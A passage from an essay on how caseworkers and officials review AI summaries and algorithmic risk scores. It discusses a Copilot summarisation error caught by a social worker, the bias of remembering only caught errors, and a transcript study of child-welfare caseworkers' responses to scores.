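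People are more likely to remember errors that someone caught. A participant in *Fault Lines* recalled a social worker who had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment and found that the summary described something completely different. If she had not read it, the person in her care might have received the wrong care plan. The story is good evidence that reading matters, but if another social worker had accepted a similar summary unread, nobody would have had a near miss to describe. An official who catches four wrong letters and misses six will remember only the four she caught, unless appeals bring the others back to her.

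Recording people while they decide avoids some of these problems. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in another American county for *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026). The caseworkers ignored scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to very high and very low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said it put too much weight on a family's history and lacked context, and they seldom changed their decision to match it.

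These transcripts fit poorly with the Allegheny accounts of deferring to the machine. The agencies' rules may explain the difference, since a score of 18 in Allegheny triggers an investigation by default. Talking a case through with colleagues may also help people hold on to their own view, as seeing others refuse first did in Milgram's experiment. The transcripts cannot settle this because they all record groups. A sole approver has nobody to talk to, so she leaves no such record. Researchers could ask her to think aloud, as Kawakami and colleagues did with their screeners, but she would then be deciding with someone watching.
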